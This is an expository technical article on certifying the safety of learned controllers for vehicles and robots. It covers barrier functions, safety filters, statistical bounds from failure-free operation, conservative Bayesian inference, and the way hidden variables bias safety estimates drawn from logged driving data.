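# Safety certification of learned controllers with hidden states and no failure data

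## What a safety certificate for a learned controller claims

A learned controller is a policy, trained on data, that turns sensor readings into the actions of a physical system, such as steering and braking a car, moving an aircraft's control surfaces, or turning a robot arm's joints. Engineers use learned controllers for tasks that are hard to program by hand, like driving from camera images. A trained network has no built-in guarantee of safety, so researchers try to add a safety certificate, a mathematical condition that keeps the system safe, or bounds its risk, as long as certain assumptions hold.

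The "as long as" matters because a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, makes this point. Most certificates assume that the training data resemble the conditions the controller will face in use, and that its sensors show everything that matters for safety. Both assumptions are weakest when the data contain no failures and the sensors miss part of the situation.

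### A car, a bus and a child

The state of a system is the set of quantities needed to predict what it does next. For a car, this includes its position and speed, the grip of its tyres, and the position and motion of everything it could hit. The observation is what the sensors report. A hidden variable, which many papers call a latent variable, is a part of the state that affects safety but that the sensors do not report. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives the example of a child who emerges from behind a large bus.

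A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m. If a child steps out 12 m ahead and stays in the lane, the car reaches the child at 9 m/s even if the brakes act at once. The car could have stopped within 12 m only if it had been travelling at 12 m/s or less.

The safe set is the set of states that count as safe, here those in which the car touches nobody. A failure is leaving that set. Just before the child appeared, the car was in the safe set and its cameras showed a clear lane. But braking could no longer prevent a collision, and if the car had no room to swerve, nothing else could either. A state is irrecoverable if it is still in the safe set but no action can prevent a failure. The term in aircraft path planning is "inevitable collision state", which *Safe Low-Altitude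 Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as a state from which every path the vehicle can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. The definition has to be looser when chance plays a part, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as irrecoverable if failure within a set time is unavoidable with high probability.

Randomness also affects what a certificate can guarantee. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every moment. At the middle level, it satisfies them with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the designer only encourages safety, usually by penalizing violations during training. Such a penalty is not a certificate, because other objectives can outweigh it. For this reason, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually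 Safe?* (2026), a critical review of barrier methods, calls systems at the lowest level "safety-informed" at best.

The natural quantity for the middle level is the safe probability, the chance of staying in the safe set until a stated time. Jing and Nakahira write it as the probability that the state is safe at every step from time t to the end of the episode, H. Their certificate must guarantee that this probability stays at or above 1 − ε for a chosen tolerance ε. The end time is part of the claim because risk can accumulate over a longer period. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passing a parked bus at 15 m/s has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a child it cannot avoid. Its safe probability is 99.99 percent for one bus and, if the encounters are independent, about 90 percent for a thousand.

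### Forward invariance and barrier functions

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. This is the formal version of "start safe, stay safe", and most certificates aim at it. The safe set itself will rarely do, since it contains irrecoverable states. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet. A certificate needs a smaller set inside the safe set, made up of states from which the system can still avoid failure. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and keep "safe set" for the smaller one, a difference in usage that can confuse anyone who moves between papers.)

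A barrier function h describes such a smaller set by assigning each state a number that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. For the car and a stationary obstacle at distance d, h can be the distance minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/12, where v is the speed. With the child 12 m away, h = 12 − 18.75 = −6.75, so the car is outside the set even though it hasn't hit anyone.

The condition on the controller is one inequality, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present as the outcome of a line of work going back to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s:

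dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the chosen action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h must not fall at all. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, h can decay no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero in finite time. Nagumo's condition applied only on the boundary, but extending it to the whole set gives a rule that a controller can follow at every moment, even far from the boundary.

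In the braking example, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/6), where u is the car's acceleration, so the inequality sets an upper limit on u. At 15 m/s and 33.75 m from the obstacle, h is 15 and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed and 25 m away, h is 6.25 and the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder. At 18.75 m, h is 0 and only full braking satisfies the condition.

This works because h includes the stopping distance. If h were only the gap, h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which braking cannot change instantly. At a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 12 m, the inequality would become −15 ≥ −12, which is false whatever the controller does. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* makes the general point that writing safety into a controller as a hard constraint does not guarantee safety unless some available action satisfies the constraint at all future times. Finding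 a function with that property is the difficult part of the method, and requires knowing how the system moves and how hard it can brake, turn or climb.

### Safety filters and backup policies

A safety filter between the learned controller and the machine can enforce the barrier condition, so the condition need not be built into the controller. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if the check fails. In the standard version, given by Ames and colleagues, the filter selects the action closest to the proposal among all those that satisfy the inequality, so a proposal that already satisfies it passes unchanged.

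Another design switches outright to a backup policy, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the backup policy, started there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere it can remain safely indefinitely. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is recoverable. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a broken-down truck 30 m ahead, and its filter checks twice a second. Holding speed for half a second leaves 22.5 m, more than the 18.75 m the car needs to stop, so the filter accepts. Holding speed for another half second would leave only 15 m, so the filter rejects that action and switches to braking, and the car stops 3.75 m short of the truck.

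A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states. The filter accepts an action only if it leads to a recoverable state. If the filter refuses an action, the backup policy takes over, and one step of that policy from a recoverable state leads to another. The main attraction of filters is that this proof holds for any learned controller, however badly trained, so engineers need not analyse the network, even after retraining it.

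The idea predates neural controllers and applies equally to human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The right backup depends on the machine. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft in flight cannot, so its backup may end in a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

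According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and vehicles, a filter also needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution. Every check above used the true distance to the obstacle, whereas a filter in practice must rely on sensor readings.

### Certificate and approval

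In engineering and law, "certification" usually means a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements, as described in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021). This meaning is easily confused with the mathematical one, so "approval" is the better word for a regulator's or assessor's decision that a system may be used, and "certificate" for the mathematical condition.

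Neither a safety theorem nor an authority's approval requires the other. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, which require manufacturers to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the demonstration rests on audited safety management, testing and continued monitoring. A barrier function could be one of many pieces of evidence in such a case.

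In conventional control, mathematical safety guarantees and regulatory certification were more closely linked. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes a tradition in which engineers framed safety as forward invariance and agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certified systems. Vision systems and neural policies make this arrangement harder to maintain because they are hard to verify formally.

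### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that the data resemble the conditions of use. Dietterich (2025) notes in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the controller operates mostly in a region that the data cover poorly, its error there can be arbitrarily large. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions of use. New weather or a new city can cause it. Hidden variables can also cause it, when the drivers who produced the data reacted to things the log doesn't record.

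Authors often consider the assumption that the state is observed so basic that they state it only once. Brunke and colleagues assume direct access to measurements of the state, possibly noisy ones, and do not address how to estimate it. Jing and Nakahira observe that existing certificates commonly need both a complete model of the dynamics and a fully observable state. They need the state because h cannot be evaluated at an unknown state.

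In the bus example, if the lane looks clear for 80 m, a filter working from the camera computes h = 80 − 18.75 = 61.25 and lets the car hold its speed. With the child included, the true value is −6.75. The arithmetic and the theorem are correct, but the theorem's premise is false. More training on the same images would not help, because a street can produce identical images with or without a child behind the bus. Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that a filter must treat two states alike if they give it the same information. It can either slow down for both or risk a failure in one.

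Slowing down for hidden obstacles requires an assumption about what might be there. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats every blind region as possibly occupied and computes the positions an unseen obstacle could reach at a known maximum speed. Its filter accepts only actions that leave the robot a backup manoeuvre avoiding all those positions. The guarantee covers every hidden movement within that speed limit. The limit has to come from a source other than the sensors, and setting it high makes the robot slow down at every corner.

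A hidden variable can also be a condition, such as the road's grip. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the same car needs about 28 m to stop, and a camera may show little sign of the reduced grip. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a filter's assumptions hold. Outside this domain, the filter keeps acting but its certificate no longer guarantees anything, and a deployed system generally cannot detect that it has left this domain.

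### Why the data lack failures

Records of failures would help with both assumptions, by showing where the controller goes wrong and which unseen things matter. They are scarce, partly because failures are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, cite an average of about 100 million miles of driving per fatal event at the level of human drivers. They argue that rarity makes it harder to train a network, as well as to count failures. Training adjusts a network using an average computed from the data, and if only a share ρ of the data carries information about safety, the rest mostly adds noise. Under a simplifying independence assumption, they show that the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what the informative events alone would give, or at least a million times if one event in a million is informative. The informative events include near misses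 as well as crashes, since a network also has to learn how crashes are avoided.

Producing failures on purpose takes a lot of work, even in a laboratory where nobody gets hurt. *EgoRecovery* (2026), a project on teaching robots to recover from mistakes, reports that, for each example, someone must stage the failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot through the correction, and reset the hardware. The project turned to filming people recovering from similar mistakes, which takes far less work but does not record what a robot's motors should do.

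Skilled operators avoid the states that matter most to a safety analysis. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses this avoidance to infer the failure set when it is hard to write down, as with tailgating. The inference can be wrong, since experts may never enter a safe state simply because it is out of their way.

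Data collectors then remove some of the remaining failures. In *COFFAIL*, a dataset of robot coffee-making that includes anomalies, Mitrevski and Salunke (2026) note that large robot-learning datasets contain only or mainly successful runs. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of such datasets, adds that researchers frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely. This is sensible for teaching a robot to make coffee, but it leaves little data for estimating the risk of failure.

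Developers and researchers offer several kinds of evidence in place of failure data. They count the hours or miles that a system has run without failure. They prove theorems about controllers that work from estimates or images, compute long-term risk from safe data and known dynamics, and simulate failures. They also calibrate error bounds on held-out data, test filters and failure monitors in the laboratory, and check during operation whether a guarantee still applies. Once a system is on the road or in the air, its field record and accidents also become evidence.

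## What operation without failures can show

The most direct substitute for failure data is a long record of operation without failures. Simple statistics turn this record into an upper bound on the failure rate, without any knowledge of how the controller works.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a controller goes through n trials, which could be miles, trips or hours, and in each it has the same unknown probability p of failing, independently of the others. It completes all n without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. The bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5 percent chance:

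(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without failure give a bound of about 0.3 percent per trial.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a controller with a failure rate above the bound would complete the test without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular controller's failure rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

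For a target of one death in 10^8 hours, the bound requires 3 × 10^8 hours without a death. One vehicle running day and night would need about 34,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand vehicles would need about 34 years. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10^8 hours, even if the engineers leave the controller unchanged. If they repair it, the earlier hours were recorded with a different controller.

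### The infeasibility arguments

This problem first arose in aviation, where civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this rate still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, each of which adds risk.

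In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one unit until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 units until the first failure would take 114 years.

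Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, six fixes reduced the failure probability per input from nearly 1 to below 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But testing finds the frequent bugs early and leaves the rare ones, so finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

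Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability they give it of running for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of surviving the next billion. Anyone who wants strong assurance from a test of practical length must therefore already believe strongly that the system is reliable.

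Western aviation regulators dealt with this by accepting evidence that developers followed high-quality practices, instead of requiring a statistical demonstration for design faults (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). This approach works poorly for learned controllers because they are hard to verify.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the classical calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Some of the comparisons in the report required hundreds of billions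 of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Commercial driverless fleets have since covered distances comparable to 275 million miles, but only after release and with software that changed during that time.

### When the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the test resembles later use. Suppose a controller fails whenever it meets a certain condition, such as a particular kind of glare, and the condition occurs on average once per million miles on the test roads. The controller has a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of driving a million test miles without a failure. If it does, the 3/n bound is 3 failures per million miles, which is correct for the test roads, where the true rate is 1 per million.

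Suppose the developer then moves the controller to a region where the condition occurs once in 10^4 miles. The true failure rate there is 100 per million miles, 33 times the bound. The developer could not have predicted this from the test record, because it contains no encounter with the condition.

Testing can still give a bound after such a move if there is a limit on how much the two places differ. If no condition is more than R times as frequent in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most R times the rate in testing. Here R is 100, so a valid bound would be 300 failures per million miles. But R has to cover every condition that affects safety, including hidden variables that nobody logged, and there is no finite R if a condition occurs in use but never in testing.

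Another approach is to estimate a separate failure rate for each situation, as in *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned perception components. An assessor can then weight the rates by how often each situation is expected in a new city. This makes better use of the data when the log identifies the situations that matter. It does not help with situations that the test never included or that look the same in the log, such as an empty pavement behind a bus and one with a child on it.

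### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before road tests begin, developers have usually simulated the car, tried it on closed tracks and verified some of its parts. A Bayesian calculation can take account of this evidence, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

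Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to cars.

The assessor first states a partial belief that, with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor may also set a lower bound on the rate, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this partial belief.

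The next step is to find the prior distribution that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε. For a test without failures, this prior has two points. It puts probability θ at exactly ε, because among systems that meet the goal, those with failure rate ε are the least likely to pass without a failure. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among systems that violate the claim, those with failure rates closest to p are the most likely to pass without a failure.

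Finally, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the claim after n miles without failure:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Every other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives at least this much confidence.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that a car is as safe as the average human driver, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The engineering goal is a hundred times stricter, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and before testing the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets it. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, so the test has to multiply them by only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the classical 275 million. An assessor with only 10 percent prior confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the classical figure.

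The formula also shows that passing the shorter test is weak evidence of safety. A car just worse than the average human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death 47 percent of the time. With 50 percent prior confidence, the required distance is 273 million miles, almost the classical figure. With 95 percent, it is zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence before the test. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the rate is below ε, since the stated prior belief gives no reason to trust any lower rate.

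The method is practical for less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim to be supported is one in 1,000. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule.

An assessment is conservative only for a given claim, model and set of beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst prior for a different claim, that the software will handle its next m demands correctly. This prior differs from the one above. They describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute".

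### Tests that are not independent

The formula assumes that failures on different miles are independent, but failures tend to cluster. A vehicle that enters difficult conditions usually stays in them for a while, and one error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure, and include the assessor's doubts about independence. They find that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, more failure-free operation eventually reduces confidence in the system.

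A long record without failures can be evidence for the worse of two cars. Suppose a bad car fails on every wet mile, and 2 percent of miles are wet. If the wet miles are scattered at random, the car has almost no chance of driving 1,000 miles without failure. If they all come in one long season, it has nearly a 98 percent chance, and its chance of driving 100,000 miles without failure may be just as high if the dry season is long enough. A good car that fails at random, on average once in 10,000 miles, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of driving that far without failure. A perfect record over 100,000 miles is therefore evidence for the bad car in a dry season.

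The paradox disappears if the assessor has grounds to give some probability to a car with no faults at all, since such a car passes a test of any length. Otherwise, a little doubt about independence is enough to produce the paradox. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100 when the engineering goal is 1 in 10,000. If they allow any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as operation without failures continues. The smaller the doubt, the longer the simple model remains a good approximation.

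### Systems and surroundings that change after testing

When developers update software or move vehicles to new places, they must decide how much of the old operating record still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns, linked by a single belief, held with probability φ, that the new conditions are no worse than the old.

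In one example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 to 9 percent. For each season, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure probability per scenario is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 percent confident that this probability is no higher in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence that the summer probability is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises it to 89.9 percent. Those winter scenarios add only as much confidence as about 120 more summer scenarios would, and each further winter scenario adds less.

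The method applies only when the new conditions are easier than the old ones, so it could not justify the move in the glare example above. An assessor who does not know about the glare might even be confident that the new region is no worse.

Changes to the software raise the same question. A similar belief can connect the old version to the new one, but it is harder to justify here. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to learned components may just move the failure probability up and down without a clear downward trend.

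### Staged deployment

A developer can also start with a few vehicles and add more as the failure-free record grows, instead of claiming lifetime safety in advance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, provided feedback from use will quickly reduce the uncertainty.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such a fleet can grow, using a procedure they call "confidence bootstrapping". An assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. After a period without mishaps, the calculation finds the worst prior consistent with that probability and uses it to give a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation over which the chance of any mishap stays below a chosen limit. The table gives the prior probability needed for 95 percent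 confidence in no mishaps.

| Future operation covered, as a multiple of past operation | The same in calendar time, for a fleet growing at a constant rate | Prior probability of no fault needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

With a prior probability of 92 percent and a fleet of constant size, two months without a mishap support confidence in the next ten months of operation. A growing fleet does the same amount of driving in less time, so this period is shorter. If the company opens another factory, the period shortens immediately and lengthens again only as the fleet accumulates operation without mishaps.

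The last row shows the limit of the method, since an assessor who wants to cover a hundred times the past operation needs almost as much confidence beforehand as afterwards. Bishop and colleagues write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". The method works best for a system that does a fixed job in a controlled place, such as a heavy truck in a mine. For cars sold to the public, they consider it suitable only for early operation, between upgrades. A single mishap reduces confidence to zero because it proves that the system has a fault. Until a mishap happens, other people on the road share the risk that the developer has accepted.

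### What the log has to record

A correct count of failures may still leave out something important. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss) or by stopping a safe one (a false alarm). The assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor meets a goal of about one error in 10^10 decisions. The monitor runs without error until the assessor reaches 95 percent confidence in some bound, and then it makes one error. They ask how many further correct decisions would restore the 95 percent confidence.

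If the log records only that an error occurred, the further operation required levels off at roughly 10^10 decisions. If the log also records the kind of error, and the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind, the requirement after a first run of about 9 × 10^11 decisions is about 10^13, a thousand times as many. If the log records the kind but the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total error rate, no amount of further operation is enough. Under the worst prior, a good monitor may then make false alarms but never misses, so a single miss rules out the good monitor.

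The assessor who ignored the type of error got a result that was too optimistic, even though the method was meant to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad correct this by calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and keeping the lowest result. The type of error makes no difference while there are no failures, so its absence from the log can go unnoticed until the first failure.

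Labels are also hard to obtain. When a monitor brakes and nothing happens, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

In the published example, 90 percent prior confidence reduces the required mileage from 476 million miles to 69 million, so the result depends on how well that confidence is justified. A failure-free road test cannot provide the justification, because the calculation already uses that evidence.

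The developer's record with earlier products could provide evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini give the standard formula for the probability that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts, with no prior opinion, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight attempts therefore give a probability of 90 percent. Here, a success is a product that met its engineering goal. If the goal were 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, showing by mileage alone that one earlier car met it would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, and the developer would need eight such cars to reach 90 percent. The new car would also have to be similar enough to the earlier ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

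Engineers have been wrongly confident in systems without such a record before. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both were expensive systems that their developers had verified extensively.

Proofs are a better source of confidence, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, may not match reality. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing the confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would set θ to the fraction of similarly verified past systems that turned out to be free of safety faults,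 then lower it somewhat out of caution. This is the most convincing proposal for a vehicle in a closed site. On public roads, dangerous situations can be hard to detect and harder to resolve, and how well the safety subsystem works depends on which situations the learned controller gets the car into.

The prior also has to cover the conditions that the road test missed. A verified braking system gives good grounds for confidence about obstacles that its sensors report in time, but not about a child hidden behind a bus. Simulations may also leave out this case, even if they are run millions of times.

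## How hidden variables bias safety estimates from logged data

The statistics of failure-free operation apply once a controller has driven. Before then, its developer may try to estimate its safety from logs of another driver, by counting how often each action led to a failure in each situation. This works if the log contains everything the driver reacted to, but if something is missing, a dangerous action can look safe. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and they call a hidden variable that influences both the choice of action and its outcome a confounder.

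### A driver who sees more than the camera

Jing and Nakahira give a small example with two actions and a hidden variable that has two possible values. Their numbers are abstract, but they can represent a car passing a parked bus. Half the time, a child is behind the bus. The driver can see the child's feet under the bus, but the car's camera does not show them. If there is no child, carrying on is always safe, and braking is safe 90 percent of the time because a car behind may hit the braking car. If there is a child, carrying on is safe only 10 percent of the time, and braking is always safe.

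When there is no child, the driver carries on half the time and brakes the other half. When there is a child, the driver always brakes. Every logged case of carrying on therefore comes from a street without a child, so in the log carrying on is safe with probability 1. A controller that sees only the camera image cannot tell whether there is a child. If it carries on, there is a child half the time, so its chance of staying safe is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

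The log even makes braking look like the less safe of the two actions, when it is actually the safer one. Two thirds of the braking records come from streets with a child, where braking is always safe, so braking is safe in 96.7 percent of its records. The true figure for a controller that cannot see the child is 95 percent. Failures occur in 2.5 percent of the logged passes, all while the driver was braking, so a developer who studied them might conclude that the car should brake less.

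The general formula shows where the bias comes from. Let x be the visible state, w the hidden variable, u the action and x′ the next visible state. For a controller that cannot see w, the probability of reaching x′ is

Σ_w P(w | x) · P(x′ | x, u, w)

In the log, each value of w also has a weight π_b(u | x, w), the probability that the operator chooses u when the hidden variable is w:

Σ_w P(w | x) · π_b(u | x, w) · P(x′ | x, u, w) / Σ_w P(w | x) · π_b(u | x, w)

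The two expressions agree if the operator's choice does not depend on w. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) points out that a hidden variable causes this bias only if the policy that produced the data had access to it. If the camera-only controller had produced the log, the developer would have found the correct figure of 55 percent. Jing and Nakahira call the difference a "spurious" distribution shift, because the road and the car behave the same way in both cases.

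### Why more data do not help

Recording more data from the same driver makes a biased estimate more precise but does not correct it. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) explain in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* that confounded data generally cannot determine the effect of a new policy, "regardless of the sample size". Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show this in a simulation in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*. As they add recorded trajectories, the bias of a standard estimator stays the same, while the bias of an estimator that corrects for confounding falls to zero.

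Robots can produce confounded logs without any human driver. Juliani and colleagues describe robots that collect data in a controlled setting with extra sensors and then have to work without those sensors. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) create the same mismatch in the video game Pong by hiding the opponent from the learner but not from the expert who produced the data. The expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the data than they are. Standard learning algorithms trained on these games did not find an effective policy.

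The direct remedy is to let the new controller choose its own actions and to record what happens. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this removes the confounding, but someone has to bear the consequences of the trials. In the bus example, 45 percent of the trials that test carrying on would end in failure.

### Bounds that need no assumption about the hidden variable

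The log does support the weaker conclusion that carrying on is safe with a probability between 0.25 and 1. The driver carried on in a quarter of all passes, safely every time. Nobody knows what would have happened if the driver had carried on in the other three quarters. The probability is 0.25 if carrying on would always have led to a failure in those passes, and 1 if it never would have. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) attributes this kind of bound to Manski's 1990 work and notes that it holds under any amount of hidden confounding.

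| Action | Safe probability in the log | True value for a controller that cannot see the child | Bounds without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 96.7% | 95% | 72.5% to 97.5% |
| Carry on | 100% | 55% | 25% to 100% |

The two ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the log which action is safer. A designer who compares the worst cases would choose braking, which is correct here. But braking's worst-case safe probability is 72.5 percent, which is too low to certify it at a tolerance of 20 percent, even though its true safe probability is 95 percent.

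The bounds become much wider over many steps. Li and colleagues extend the lower bound to sequences of actions. At each step, they use the logged outcome for the share of cases in which the operator took the action being evaluated, and they assume the worst possible next state for the rest. For a car that brakes at ten buses in a row, this gives a lower bound of 0.725¹⁰, or about 4 percent, when the true value is 60 percent. The bound is more useful for learning than for certification. In confounded versions of twelve Atari games, an algorithm trained on it consistently outperformed the standard one. Juliani and colleagues compute an upper bound that helps simulated robots explore, but an upper bound on safety cannot be used for certification.

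To narrow the range, a developer has to assume something about the hidden variable. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) calls the bounds "typically vacuous" otherwise. The usual assumption limits how strongly the hidden variable influenced the operator. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that knowing the hidden variable changes the odds of the operator taking an action by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding, and larger values allow more. The developer cannot determine the right Γ from the log and has to choose it using knowledge of the operator and the task.

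The assumption also becomes less useful when an operator makes many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) develops such bounds for a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in medical examples, conclusions about the better treatment could still hold with a Γ above 5 if confounding affected only one decision, but the bounds became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5 if it affected every decision. Driving involves many decisions, and each may depend on something missing from the log.

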